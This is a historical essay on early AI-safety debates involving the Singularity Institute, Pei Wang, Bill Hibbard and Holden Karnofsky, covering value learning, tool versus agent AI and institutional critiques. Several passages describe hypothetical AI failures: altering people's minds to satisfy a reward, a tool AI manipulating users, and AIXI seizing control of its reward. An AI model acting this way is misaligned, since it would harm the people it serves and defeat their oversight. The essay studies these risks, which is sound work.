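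People close to the institute were still reading Goertzel's work on safety in 2015. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, cites a 2012 paper by Goertzel and Joel Pitt in a discussion of how machines might learn values (*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, 2015).

### Where the dialogue with Wang stalled

Pei Wang, a researcher at Temple University who edited the field's journal, exchanged letters with Muehlhauser for two weeks in April 2012. He agreed that AGI safety was important but rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to speed up safety research and slow down work on AGI. He said nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down.

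The two had different kinds of machine in mind. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources, and he thought an adaptive system's goals would change with its experience. Its designers would choose its first goals, but the goals it derived from them need not follow logically. He concluded that no design could guarantee safety, just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals, and that education would matter more than design. Wang also said that AGI researchers had ignored Friendly AI mainly because they had not bothered to criticize it.

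Muehlhauser accepted that Friendly AI currently looked impossible and might prove incoherent, but thought this was a reason to study it. When Wang said that only more research on all related topics would bring more safety, Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same about research on making bird flu deadlier. He then distinguished a system's final goals from the intermediate goals it adopts to achieve them. A machine may constantly change those intermediate goals and still protect its final goals, since keeping them makes it more likely to achieve them. Wang replied the next day that they had made their beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would be an inefficient use of their time.

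Muehlhauser and Wang stopped just as they reached a question they might have been able to work on. Muehlhauser's argument depends on a machine whose final goals are separate from everything it learns, and Wang did not think an AGI would be like that. But as some LessWrong readers pointed out, if Wang is right that nobody can fix an AGI's goals in advance and that upbringing cannot guarantee them, there is more reason to hesitate before building one.

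Other readers were divided. One found Wang more convincing because he made sense without jargon, and several told Muehlhauser that sending a professor so many links to LessWrong posts was condescending. But some of the institute's supporters came away with a worse opinion of Wang and his field. One reader said the dialogues had lowered his respect for mainstream AI researchers.

### Hibbard's quarrel with the institute

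In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, published a plan for making superintelligent machines safe. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

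Hibbard's first dispute with the institute was mostly about politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and build their own values into them, such as profit and military power. He thought only a public movement and government regulation could prevent this, and the institute had dismissed regulation as unworkable. He also objected that its guidelines used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a rich organization could define them to suit itself. He accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process" and said that it reminded him of the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s.

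Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. In an email of 29 May, Hibbard (2003) replied that his argument rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate it. He also drafted a regulation when the institute asked for one. Goertzel joined the discussion, and another email from Hibbard (2003) quotes Goertzel's opinion that the main division was between people who expected a hard takeoff and people who expected a gradual one. Hibbard feared large organizations partly because he thought they would have time to take over a small group's ideas.

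Two years later, Hibbard thought the institute had improved. Its new proposal, Collective Volition, was to have a powerful but non-sentient process predict what humanity would collectively want, and use the answer as the AI's values. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard noted that the undefined terms were gone, and even thought the theory resembled his own, apart from a confusion about prediction. But he doubted that the calculation would ever settle on one answer, and still thought the institute was ignoring politics. If the institute got close to building AI, he expected the US government to take over the project, much as it had tried to suppress an encryption device that a Wisconsin professor had invented in 1977.

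The proposal also mocked AIs that value signs of happiness by imagining one that covers the universe with little smiley faces. In 2006 Yudkowsky used the same image in a draft book chapter, this time against Hibbard by name. Hibbard was indignant, and in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) he argued that the example makes contradictory assumptions, because the AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a tiny picture of a smile from a human face, a distinction even simple programs can learn to make. He concluded that Yudkowsky preferred "drama over reason".

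In an email of 6 June, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that he had singled Hibbard out because the editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal. He promised to link to any reply in a footnote, however the conversation went, and the printed chapter has such a footnote. But he still disagreed with Hibbard on the substance. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count, and that by the time it can make them, it is too powerful to correct. In his view the AI is its code, and Hibbard was wrong to imagine that it would look over the code and hand it back if the code did the wrong thing.

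In *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky counted the concepts an AI could learn when trained to recognize smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. There are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort those images into smiles and non-smiles, and each is a different concept. Any realistic set of examples fits an enormous number of these concepts, and which one the AI learns depends on how it generalizes. He illustrated the danger of it learning the wrong one with a story about an army program that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones while its makers thought it was detecting tanks, though he admitted that he had never found the story's original source.

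Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a drawing from a face, but it might know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue whatever its early training had made it value. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore later made a related objection.

The post was also insulting. Yudkowsky wrote that no one has to pass a test before talking about AI morality, and used Hibbard to illustrate the point. One commenter objected to Yudkowsky's belittling tone. Another agreed with the general argument but understood Hibbard's indignation, and called the smiley faces one of the stupidest examples Yudkowsky could have chosen. He suggested instead an AI that makes everyone truly content by putting a drug in the water supply.

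### The dialogue with Hibbard

Hibbard's conversation with Muehlhauser, from April to July 2012, was much friendlier. Hibbard thought the institute was too pessimistic about teaching human values to machines, since people learn one another's values by living together and a smarter machine should be better at it. Muehlhauser replied that a machine able to learn human values would not necessarily be motivated to act on them. He said that getting the first superintelligence to act on them would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

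Hibbard then argued that every reasonable person regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so an AI would avoid it under a broad range of methods for combining people's values. Muehlhauser answered that many people think some fates are worse than death, that some philosophers would welcome a painless end to humanity, and that nobody has defined "human" precisely enough for a machine. Hibbard changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" and withdrew the word "broad". Muehlhauser apologized for reading Hibbard's claim as covering almost any method.

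These were small adjustments, and neither man changed his main view. Muehlhauser kept asking why Hibbard was less worried about the technical problem. Hibbard attributed this to different intuitions and said he had no proof of a solution. He was more afraid that a small group would use AI to dominate everyone else. Muehlhauser said he shared this fear and was not sure which problem was harder. Hibbard said he would like the institute to take up this political problem and hoped Muehlhauser's appointment was a step towards that.

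### The error that Hibbard admitted

In September 2012, Hibbard conceded in a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, that his old plan would fail. By 2008 he had refined it so that the AI would value people's long-term life satisfaction, but he now saw that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy.

A person's satisfaction depends on both her circumstances and her dispositions, meaning what she wants and how easily she is pleased. Hibbard wanted an AI that made people more satisfied by improving their circumstances. But an AI that maximizes satisfaction can change either circumstances or dispositions, and will choose whichever gives more satisfaction for less effort. If someone longs to walk again after a spinal injury, repairing the spine might take years of research, while altering her brain so that she no longer minds might take an afternoon. Better recognition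 of human emotions, which was Hibbard's answer in 2006, would not help, because the AI would be right that the patient was satisfied.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, called this "corrupting the reward generator". To avoid it, he proposed that the AI judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. In the notation above, it would estimate how people with their original dispositions, d₀, would rate the whole outcome, including what had been done to them. Most people would hate the idea of being altered into contentment, so the AI would have no reason to alter them.

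Because people change, a fixed d₀ would hold humanity to the values of one date. If the AI instead keeps updating d₀, it may again have a reason to influence the people whose values it will read. Armstrong studied a closely related conflict, in which an agent that is still learning its values has a motive to manipulate the learning process. Hibbard believed that an AI with a model of itself could avoid this too.

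He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with discovering his error. Hutter's 2005 book described the general problem with reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to act to maximize a reward. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), presented at the AGI-11 conference, Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner's only goal is to maximize its expected rewards. This does not match human goals, so the learner would often work against people. Dewey proposed agents that treat the right values as unknown and learn about them from evidence.

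Hibbard did not credit Yudkowsky. He wrote that the smiley-face claim was still mistaken, and that his own admission had made it "moot". He had a point, because mistaking pictures for people and altering people are different failures, and he had only admitted to the second. But Yudkowsky had described that one too. Near the end of the 2008 post, he predicted that even if the AI's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. The commenter's example of a drug in the water supply, four years before Hibbard's note, was even closer to what Hibbard admitted. Hibbard might well have accepted the argument sooner if Yudkowsky had led with an example of altering people and left out the insults.

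The institute may deserve some indirect credit. Dewey's short reference list includes the chapter in which Yudkowsky attacked Hibbard. Dewey was also a research associate of the institute at about this time, although he may have written the paper before he became one. In February 2011 the institute's staff had told Karnofsky that they hoped to make connections at the conference for a future Friendly AI team, and that a research fellow was trying to get a paper or two accepted. So part of the institute's argument probably did reach Hibbard, in mathematical form and through someone who had not ridiculed him. However, Hutter's book came out before the quarrel of 2006, and Hibbard could have found the problem there without the institute.

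The dialogue with Muehlhauser was probably not what changed Hibbard's mind. On 20 April, less than two weeks into it, Hibbard was already citing Dewey's paper as evidence of problems with reinforcement learning, and he had his own paper on how to avoid them under review.

### The prize and what followed

The Singularity Institute had offered $1,000 for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI at the AGI-12 conference or its special track on the impacts of AGI. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* reports that Hibbard won with "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", the paper he said had replaced his old plan, and names him as one of four new research associates. He had published his admission in September, so neither honour can have prompted it, although he may have known about the prize by then. The associateship also brought little money. Associates received no salary, and *The Singularity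 Institute is expanding its research program*, an announcement on LessWrong, gives conference travel as an example of the support they got.

The relationship lasted. Hibbard and Muehlhauser published "Exploratory Engineering in AI" in the *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, in September 2014. Hibbard listed MIRI as one of his affiliations in his book. Despite Yudkowsky's earlier criticism of him, Hibbard also wrote there that Yudkowsky had been "at the forefront of warning" about machines whose instructions leave out ordinary social norms.

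Hibbard had given up a design, and with it much of his hostility to the institute, but this was not much of a conversion. He had believed in the danger all along, and he still ranked the risks as he had in 2003. In his book's chapter on politics, he argues that developers should represent the interests of all future humans and be open about their work. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings, shows him campaigning for transparency from 2015 onwards. In May 2016 he noted there that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

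### Why only Hibbard drew closer

Muehlhauser was polite to all three men, so his manners cannot explain the difference. Favours cannot explain it either. The institute had given Goertzel money, a title and a place on the Summit stage well before he wrote his post, and it gave Hibbard very little until after he had admitted his error.

Hibbard started out closer to the institute's views than Goertzel and Wang did. He already thought that AGI would be a disaster if it arrived before anyone had solved the technical and political problems. He also accepted the institute's description of AI as an agent that maximizes a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, so someone could use mathematics he trusted to show him a flaw in his plan. Goertzel and Wang did not think that real minds worked that way, so they did not think that a proof about utility maximizers applied to real minds.

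Goertzel and Wang also had more to lose than Hibbard. Hibbard was an emeritus scientist working on theory, and he had a new plan ready when he gave up his 2001 one. Goertzel was raising money for OpenCog, and Wang had spent years on his own AGI system. Muehlhauser wanted people like them to slow down. He also raised the idea with Hibbard, who thought slowing AI down was impossible, and they moved on to other topics.

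Self-interest may not fully explain Goertzel's position. He told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably destroy humanity. Muehlhauser admitted that, as of March 2012, the institute had not yet published an argument that would test this.

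## What did GiveWell's 2012 critique say, and how did the institute answer?

Holden Karnofsky wanted a clear argument from the Singularity Institute because people kept asking him whether to give it money, whereas Ben Goertzel wanted one because its supporters were telling him to stop his work. In June 2010 Karnofsky told readers of the GiveWell blog that he would eventually explain his doubts more thoroughly, and in May 2012 he did so in a very long post on LessWrong. He had already raised the post's best-known objection, about tool AI, with Jaan Tallinn.

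### The conversation with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then argued by email for about six weeks. They published the emails with a paraphrased transcript of the call, which both had edited (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call.

Tallinn was a donor to the institute and did not speak for it. He said he knew little about its research and that its main contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in the double digits, and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where doing nothing is the worst option. Karnofsky said that working on the problem now was like trying to design Facebook before the internet. Amodei thought the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply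 at all to what actually happened.

Karnofsky then asked why nobody could build a computer that worked out the consequences of different actions and only reported them. Tallinn answered that the calculation might have side effects, such as turning the whole planet into computing hardware to check an answer, and that these would be hard to rule out in a system able to rewrite its own code. Karnofsky replied by email that the system need not rewrite anything. He argued that once people knew how to make computers do arithmetic, computers overtook them almost overnight just by following human procedures on better hardware, and that the same could happen with prediction. Tallinn thanked him for raising a scenario that Tallinn "hadn't even considered".

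Tallinn replied the next day. He argued that a system unable to foresee the effects of changing its own code would not be much more powerful than its makers, while one that could foresee them and made the changes would produce the usual hard takeoff. A system that could foresee the effects of such changes but did not make them would be safe only until somebody connected it to a simple "master" program. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the system for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. Karnofsky agreed that such a system would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to take over the world, and he didn't think research on Friendliness would help with that.

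On 18 May, Karnofsky wrote his idea as a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the best action. He asked Tallinn which part worried him. Tallinn chose the prediction function, which he later called a rug with all the potential problems swept under it.

Tallinn thought Karnofsky's argument required the first AGI to be of this kind, to have no side effects, and never to be used to build a more dangerous AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all this below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, and that narrower AIs would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. By the end, neither man had changed his conclusion, but Karnofsky had said he would change his mind if he saw a convincing argument on the substance or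 a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than he did.

### The objections to the argument

Karnofsky posted the critique only on LessWrong, because he thought everyone interested would see it there. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but he said the specific arguments were his alone. Muehlhauser, Amodei and Alexander Kruel were among those who had read a draft. For a long time Karnofsky had assumed his doubts might come from his own poor understanding. After talking at length to the institute's supporters and reading whatever they sent him, he no longer thought so.

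Karnofsky argued first that a Friendly AI project would probably end in disaster even if it went to plan. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI and written a formal argument that its goals were good for people, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 per cent. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way. He also quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong regular, who compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers with decades of experience in proving systems secure still find that a proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky added that the programmers might get exactly the goals they intended and find them catastrophic, or that the AI might have a false picture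 of the world that became apparent only after it had changed the world a great deal.

His second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A route planner, for example, predicts how long each route to the airport will take and shows the fastest on a map. The user can then choose a different one, perhaps to avoid a toll. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car itself. In Karnofsky's notation, both programs calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then displays A and its likely consequences, while the agent carries A out.

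Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software either ran as a tool or easily could, so people should expect AGI to be a tool by default. He saw no reason for such a tool to deceive anyone, since its instructions would not tell it to maximize anything in the world. He thought it might also be able to help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make any earlier theory of Friendliness pointless.

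Karnofsky had heard several objections to this. Some people said that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He thought programmers could run the rewriting for a fixed number of rounds and have a better tool at the end. Others worried that a tool would need to go out and collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and display suggestions about what to collect next. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He argued that anyone that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures.

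Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute was preparing for one very specific future. If specialized AIs kept improving, they might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Programmers might also build in good behaviour without a separate theory, if they always judged intelligence by usefulness. As far as he knew, the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90 per cent.

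He did not rely on some of the more familiar objections: that AGI might be far away, less powerful than the institute expected, or more inclined to bargain with people than to attack them. He pointed out that humans have never managed to wipe out mosquitoes. If these had been the only problems, he would have found the institute's case strong enough to justify investment. He concluded that its work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect would be an increase.

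### The complaints about the organization

Karnofsky thought the weak arguments also counted against the people making them, since raising awareness of the danger was one of the institute's main goals. He also thought that claims this important should have drawn more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had not seen either man endorse the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions.

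He also complained that the institute avoided tests of its ability, such as trying to produce something outsiders would find impressive, perhaps a commercial product. Its staff and supporters seemed to him to believe, without much evidence, that they were unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and enjoyed them, but he said that writing good essays about basketball does not show that someone can play it. He suspected that the institute's belief in its own rationality led it to blame its critics' reasoning when it should have been improving its arguments.

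Karnofsky also criticized how the institute used its time and money. Staff seemed to put more effort into LessWrong posts and rationality training than into AI. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky saw the theft as a major failure of hiring or financial control, and he had not found a satisfactory public explanation.

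Some supporters still argued that even a tiny chance of success justified donating, which Karnofsky again rejected as Pascal's Mugging. He did not reject the cause, and said GiveWell planned to investigate ways to reduce the risk of human extinction. For donors who cared only about that risk, he suggested a donor-advised fund, which holds money for later gifts to charity, until a better organization came along. He thought withholding money from the institute would probably advance its mission more than donating would.

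Karnofsky specified what might change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies approved by the institute's executive director or a majority of its board. Better achievements or endorsements might also persuade him, and public statements from Thiel and Kurzweil supporting Friendliness theory would help somewhat. He hoped the post would produce arguments that convinced him, push the institute to improve, or persuade its donors to give elsewhere.

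With Muehlhauser's permission, Karnofsky printed a short response from him at the top of the post. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the tool AI objection in the second group. Karnofsky called the response "a significant mark in SI's favor".

### Yudkowsky on tool AI

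Yudkowsky replied in June, and only to the tool AI objection and the 90 per cent estimate. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) starts from the program Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn, which goes through all possible actions. No program can do that on a hard problem. A computer can easily count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's cube, but finding the shortest solution is much harder. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. An AGI would have to search selectively and settle for a good answer. Its recommendations would then depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted.

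Yudkowsky also thought that reporting the answer would be much harder than Karnofsky made it sound. Drivers can check a route because they know what roads are. But if an AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. The AI's makers could require plans that people understand, but then the AI would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease and the AI tells him that he will soon die whatever he does. The patient then kills himself, which meets his request because it ends the disease at no cost.

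A route planner could go wrong in a similar way. If its makers scored it on how accurately it predicted travel times, it would do better by recommending a slow road with steady traffic than a fast road with variable traffic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern says that Karnofsky apparently introduced the idea of tool AI, and warns that an AI built to answer questions might manipulate people into asking easy and useless ones.

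Yudkowsky's examples are a good answer to the claim that a tool would have no reason to mislead anyone, but a weaker answer to the claim that tools are safer than agents, because he never compared the two risks. Karnofsky wanted to know exactly what people gain when a human has to approve an AI's suggestions. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about this but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

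Yudkowsky had the better of the argument over whether the institute had been negligent. He listed AI researchers and science fiction writers who had thought about the problem, from I. J. Good to Isaac Asimov, and said that none of them had found tool AI the obvious solution. Karnofsky had also written that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Yudkowsky denied that software normally waits for approval, noting that cars adjust their own stability control and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. Karnofsky may have been right that practically all software can run as a tool, but these examples count against his claim that it usually does, since people often let software act on its own when waiting for a human would take too long.

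He also argued that the institute's work would not be wasted if tool AI turned out to be the best plan. Someone would still have to look at the mathematics of the design and work out what it would do in the real world, and by "Friendly AI programmer" he meant a person who did this. He complained that Tallinn had not challenged Karnofsky on this point, which was a little unfair. Tallinn had written on 17 May 2011 that the makers of such a system would benefit from safety research, though two days earlier he had agreed that the research would probably not help much once the system existed.

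Yudkowsky questioned the 90 per cent figure, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 brilliant people would miss something. Human values, he argued, are complicated but not infinitely so. He added that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years to work on the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. Here he came close to agreeing with Karnofsky, whose main complaint was that the institute's plan allowed no wrong guesses.

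In a comment under the reply, Karnofsky tried to make the dispute more precise by using the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent. Yudkowsky had said that Hutter realized, after talking to people from the institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. Karnofsky proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about it. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, carry it out by other means, and automate more of the process as their confidence grew.

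Yudkowsky missed this comment at first, but his eventual answer was the most exact part of their exchange. It also shows that he and Karnofsky could make more progress discussing equations than discussing Google Maps. AIXI predicts what it will see next by combining a huge number of possible programs, and nobody can tell what the parts of those programs stand for. Its formula can therefore score only its own sense data, not the outside world. He illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple rules, in which a small pattern called a glider moves across the board. Nobody knew how to write down a program that would have to discover what its world was made of and would still aim to produce gliders rather than the sensation of seeing them. Karnofsky's program therefore could not represent the kind of goal its users would want to give it. This was a serious problem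 for a tool based on AIXI, though not necessarily for every tool.

### Muehlhauser on everything else

In July, Muehlhauser (2012) responded to the whole critique in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that Friendly AI is very hard and suggested further ways it could fail, including that the whole idea might be incoherent. He argued that not trying would be worse, so the first objection mattered only if tool AI offered a better way, and Yudkowsky had dealt with that. Karnofsky disagreed in a comment, arguing that even if tools were no safer, some other approach might be, including one nobody had thought of yet. His logic was right, although it is hard to defend a plan against alternatives that do not exist.

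Muehlhauser also warned that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He granted that Karnofsky had not suggested building tools and stopping there. But neither he nor Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's point that such a reckless team would also ignore Friendliness theory.

Muehlhauser answered the third objection more fully. Many people thought the institute's case depended on a hard takeoff, and he admitted that its name and Yudkowsky's writing encouraged this belief. He then argued, without assuming a hard takeoff, that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, that research can improve the odds, and that some of that research may take so long that it should start now. This argument came from the outline of a paper that he, Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Nick Beckstead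 had lacked the resources to write. It addresses the charge that the institute had relied on one scenario, but not Karnofsky's suspicion that later tools would make early research worthless. Muehlhauser responded to that suspicion by saying that a team of experts could keep changing direction as AI developed.

He mostly accepted the criticisms of the organization. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, though he said it had not tried very hard to get them. He pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed the work of Yudkowsky and others close to the institute. He thought commercial products would be a distraction. He also thought a group making thirty-year forecasts could not easily test itself, but should do so where it could. He defended the time spent on LessWrong and the Singularity Summit, arguing that a research team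 would need a few million dollars a year and very able mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a movement to find them.

He disputed Karnofsky's test of rationality, saying that rational people are only slightly more likely to succeed. But he conceded the main point, that people at the institute, including himself, had often overestimated how rational they were. He answered the complaint about the theft more completely than any other. He reported that the institute had won court judgments against two former employees for the full amount and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. It now had fewer bank accounts, and at least three staff members and the treasurer checked them regularly.

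By September, Karnofsky had answered both replies and still did not recommend the institute, though he later funded work on AI risk. He accepted that some of his criticisms were weaker if the institute's mission was to reduce the danger in any way it could. But he thought a group with such a broad mission gave donors less to check and so had to be more impressive. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, but did not find them impressive enough. Muehlhauser conceded one more point. He had warned that a donor-advised fund might not follow its donors' wishes, but after looking into it he agreed that the large providers probably would.

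The critique also reached people who were undecided. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012), a LessWrong post, copied the complaints about the organization so that readers could discuss them separately. One commenter thought they only summarized what most regulars already believed. Another, who read the site mainly for its cognitive science and philosophy, said he found the critique very persuasive. He also said he had often heard people there recommend donating.

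### What the institute changed

Most of the management reforms came before the critique. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011, when the institute hired him as a researcher and Louie Helm as director of development. Before then, it had no strategic plan, no working donor database and very little direct management of its staff. Now it had all three, along with monthly progress reports. Amy Willey, hired in December 2009, had started monthly board meetings and financial reports before September 2011. Muehlhauser said the list showed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level" of organization.

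Yudkowsky replied that none of these changes could have happened without more money. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that most of them had cost very little and came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", which was close to what Karnofsky had said. Yudkowsky later explained that he had known he could not run the organization himself, and that the money had kept it going until it found someone who could.

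Muehlhauser gave Karnofsky no credit for these reforms. By his own account, he read what experts said about each problem, asked people who had solved it before, and followed their advice. Karnofsky's interview with the institute in February 2011 was early enough to have had some influence. But Muehlhauser had reason enough to change things without an outside critic. He recalled that when he arrived as an intern that April, he was uncomfortable asking anyone to donate, because he could see the institute from the inside and "it wasn't pretty". Karnofsky did not claim credit either, and wrote in the critique that the new leaders were already working on some of his complaints.

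The new financial controls also predated the critique, and the theft had prompted some of them. Publications were already increasing. In May 2012 Muehlhauser expected the institute to publish more peer-reviewed papers that year than in all previous years combined. He had a dozen in development, with outside researchers doing most of the work. The institute had also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write up Yudkowsky's decision theory for a leading philosophy journal.

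The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which trains people to reason better, became a separate organization in 2012. Karnofsky mentioned in his critique that the institute was already setting it up, so he cannot have suggested it. In internal discussions, Muehlhauser argued for launching CFAR partly because the institute's own people needed to become more rational, which was close to Karnofsky's view of them. The split may also have helped with another of Karnofsky's complaints, since the institute no longer had to do rationality training itself.

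The critique is more likely to have influenced what came afterwards. It prompted the two official replies, which made arguments that the institute had not published before. On 16 July, six days after his own reply, Muehlhauser posted "Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan: How are we doing?", which may well have been a response to Karnofsky's complaint that the institute never said where it had fallen short. Muehlhauser also said in July that the institute was starting to seek better endorsements.

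The critique's effect on the Summit is harder to judge. In July 2012 Muehlhauser was still praising the Summit as a way of attracting useful people, and in December Singularity University took it over. Giving it up brought the institute closer to the narrower organization that Karnofsky seemed to want, but that doesn't show that he caused it. The institute changed its name in January 2013, and its stated reasons had nothing to do with his post.

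In 2013 the renamed institute turned increasingly to mathematics. That June it presented "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI", on how a program could trust the improved versions of itself that it creates. The institute had planned to work on Friendly AI before the critique, as its staff had told Karnofsky in early 2011 that they hoped to assemble a team for it. Muehlhauser's reply of July 2012 also listed a series on open problems in Friendly AI among the institute's projects. The change met Karnofsky's complaint that the institute spent most of its time on other things, but the theory it now concentrated on was the work he had called probably irrelevant and possibly dangerous.

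## What turned Karnofsky from critic into funder?

Holden Karnofsky wrote on 6 September 2016 that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. On the same day, MIRI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy, where he was executive director, had granted it $500,000. Karnofsky (2016) summarized his reasons in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* and explained them at length in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. MIRI's staff had written two long replies to his 2012 critique, but he gave neither as a reason.

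### The silence of the experts

When Karnofsky first heard about the danger of AI in 2007, he accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nobody should assume it would be friendly. But he didn't feel qualified to judge the institute's arguments, so he looked at who endorsed them and found almost nobody with relevant expertise. He assumed that any topic this important would have a community of experts, and that the institute's staff were not among them. He guessed that the real experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them.

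Karnofsky considered his objection about tool AI a minor doubt until about the middle of 2011. He then raised it with the institute's supporters, who had no answer that satisfied him, and with friends in technical fields, who often found the idea of a tool intuitive. The objection became his best guess at the argument that the experts were keeping to themselves. Even if Yudkowsky's 2012 reply had refuted it perfectly, that would not have explained the experts' silence, and Karnofsky could have supposed that they had a better argument.

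He also had doubts because the institute's staff seemed to think there was a real chance they would build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. He had left this reason out of the critique.

### What he says changed his mind

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In January 2014 GiveWell began a short investigation and asked a few AI researchers for their views. By June Karnofsky was publicly guessing that the field was inactive even though action might well help. His view had therefore shifted somewhat before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out.

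Karnofsky nevertheless called the book's publication and reception his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it got a lot of positive attention, and the criticisms he saw, including those from AI researchers, did not convince him. None of these researchers argued from the difference between tools and agents, which lowered his opinion of his own best-known objection. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, who were therefore unlikely to have had rebuttals they hadn't shared.

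He also mentioned that Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed there was a value alignment problem. But Russell was already on the advisory board of CSER, the Cambridge centre, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Russell took the danger seriously, but it probably wasn't the book that persuaded him.

GiveWell paused its investigation when it heard about FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky called the conference another major update to his views, based partly on reports from people who attended. He thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. It mattered more to him that the strong counterarguments he had expected had still not appeared.

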